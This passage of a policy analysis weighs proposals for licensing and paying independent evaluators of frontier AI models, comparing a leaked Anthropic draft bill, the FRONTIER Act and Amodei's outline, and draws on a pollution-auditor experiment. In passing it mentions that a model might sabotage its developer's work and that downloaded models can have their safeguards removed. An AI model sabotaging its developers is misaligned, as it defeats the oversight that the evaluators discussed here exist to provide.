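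Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, with much looser rules for evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and they could certify themselves. The AI company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

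Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House of Representatives in July.

| | FRONTIER Act | Leaked Anthropic draft | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Register and certify themselves | Government staff or licensed private organisations |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Emergency shutdown power | Commerce Department must convince a federal court | Government can block training or release |
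| State laws on the most capable AI | Overrides many of them | Overrides many of them and limits states' power to suspend a model | States can go further in most areas |

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for these auditors. It would also have to make its own case to the court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

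The department would still depend on what the evaluators found. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator missed a danger, the government might have nothing to take to court.

Bullock also saw some merit in the draft. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his view that it improves on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. He also thinks limiting the power to shut down a model could make sense if one doesn't trust the president to use it fairly.

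Anthropic had a recent reason for such distrust, because in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. They want Congress to create an expert agency with clear legal powers, which would make such decisions less dependent on private bargaining.

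Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised proposals on requirements for evaluators and said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient one. The licences in Amodei's November outline would partly address this by setting a minimum standard, but companies could still shop among the licensed evaluators if the law let them choose.

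### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics object that Amodei's rules would be too burdensome. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Sacks argues that outside testing has fixed costs that large companies can afford and small ones can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

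The arithmetic behind this objection is sound. A $5 million evaluation would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, and half of it if it is $10 million. How much this matters depends on which companies the law covers. The proposals concern the most capable models, and a company that can afford to train one can probably afford an evaluation. Sacks's objection is stronger if the rules also cover the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Safety advocates may well want the rules to cover those models, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

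Anthropic would also gain from rules that are too light. Under its leaked draft, it could choose and pay its evaluator, and the government would struggle to block its models. The company's interest in the outcome is a good reason to read its proposals closely, but it doesn't show whether any particular rule would work.

Some advocates also doubt that Amodei's stricter plan would change much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that the major companies already test their models and allow some outside testing. The important questions are who decides whether a report is good enough and what happens if it isn't. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban it.

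### Delay and scarce expertise

Sacks has also criticised a related proposal for an industry-funded body that would test models before release. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where people queue for driving licences, and predicts that China will win the race if American models have to wait in line (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

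If a law required every model to undergo a review like METR's of Anthropic's February report before release, each release would be delayed by about two months, or METR would have to do quicker and shallower work.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait because they can start while a model is still in training. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also delay only the use of a powerful new model to help build its successor. Customers could use the model in the meantime, though this would expose the public to any danger the evaluators hadn't found yet.

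Requiring a licence doesn't increase the number of people who know how to evaluate a frontier model. Even METR has had gaps in its expertise. Strict requirements would at first reduce the number of evaluators and lengthen queues, but lax ones would admit people who can't do the work.

The methods are also unfinished. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Business Standard that the government can't enforce a limit on models' capabilities until somebody can measure them reliably.

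Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that placing evaluators inside a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Effective challenge in banks depends on similar conditions. Apollo evaluates AI models and could gain work from a law requiring embedded evaluators, but JPMorgan's experience supports the point about influence.

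### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The clearest evidence about paid auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly selected group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

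Under the usual system, auditors reported many plants' emissions as just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

Anthropic's leaked draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants the company's business next year would still have a reason to be lenient this year. The usual system in Gujarat creates the same incentive. So does Europe's system of notified bodies, although those bodies need official authorisation.

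The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Measuring emissions is also simpler than judging whether an AI model might sabotage its developer's work, and a second evaluator can't always repeat the first one's test.

Random assignment would be hard to copy for AI while so few organisations can do the work. A central fund would be easier. AI companies could pay into it according to their size, and the government could pay the evaluators from it. Basing contributions on size would also answer part of Sacks's objection about fixed costs.
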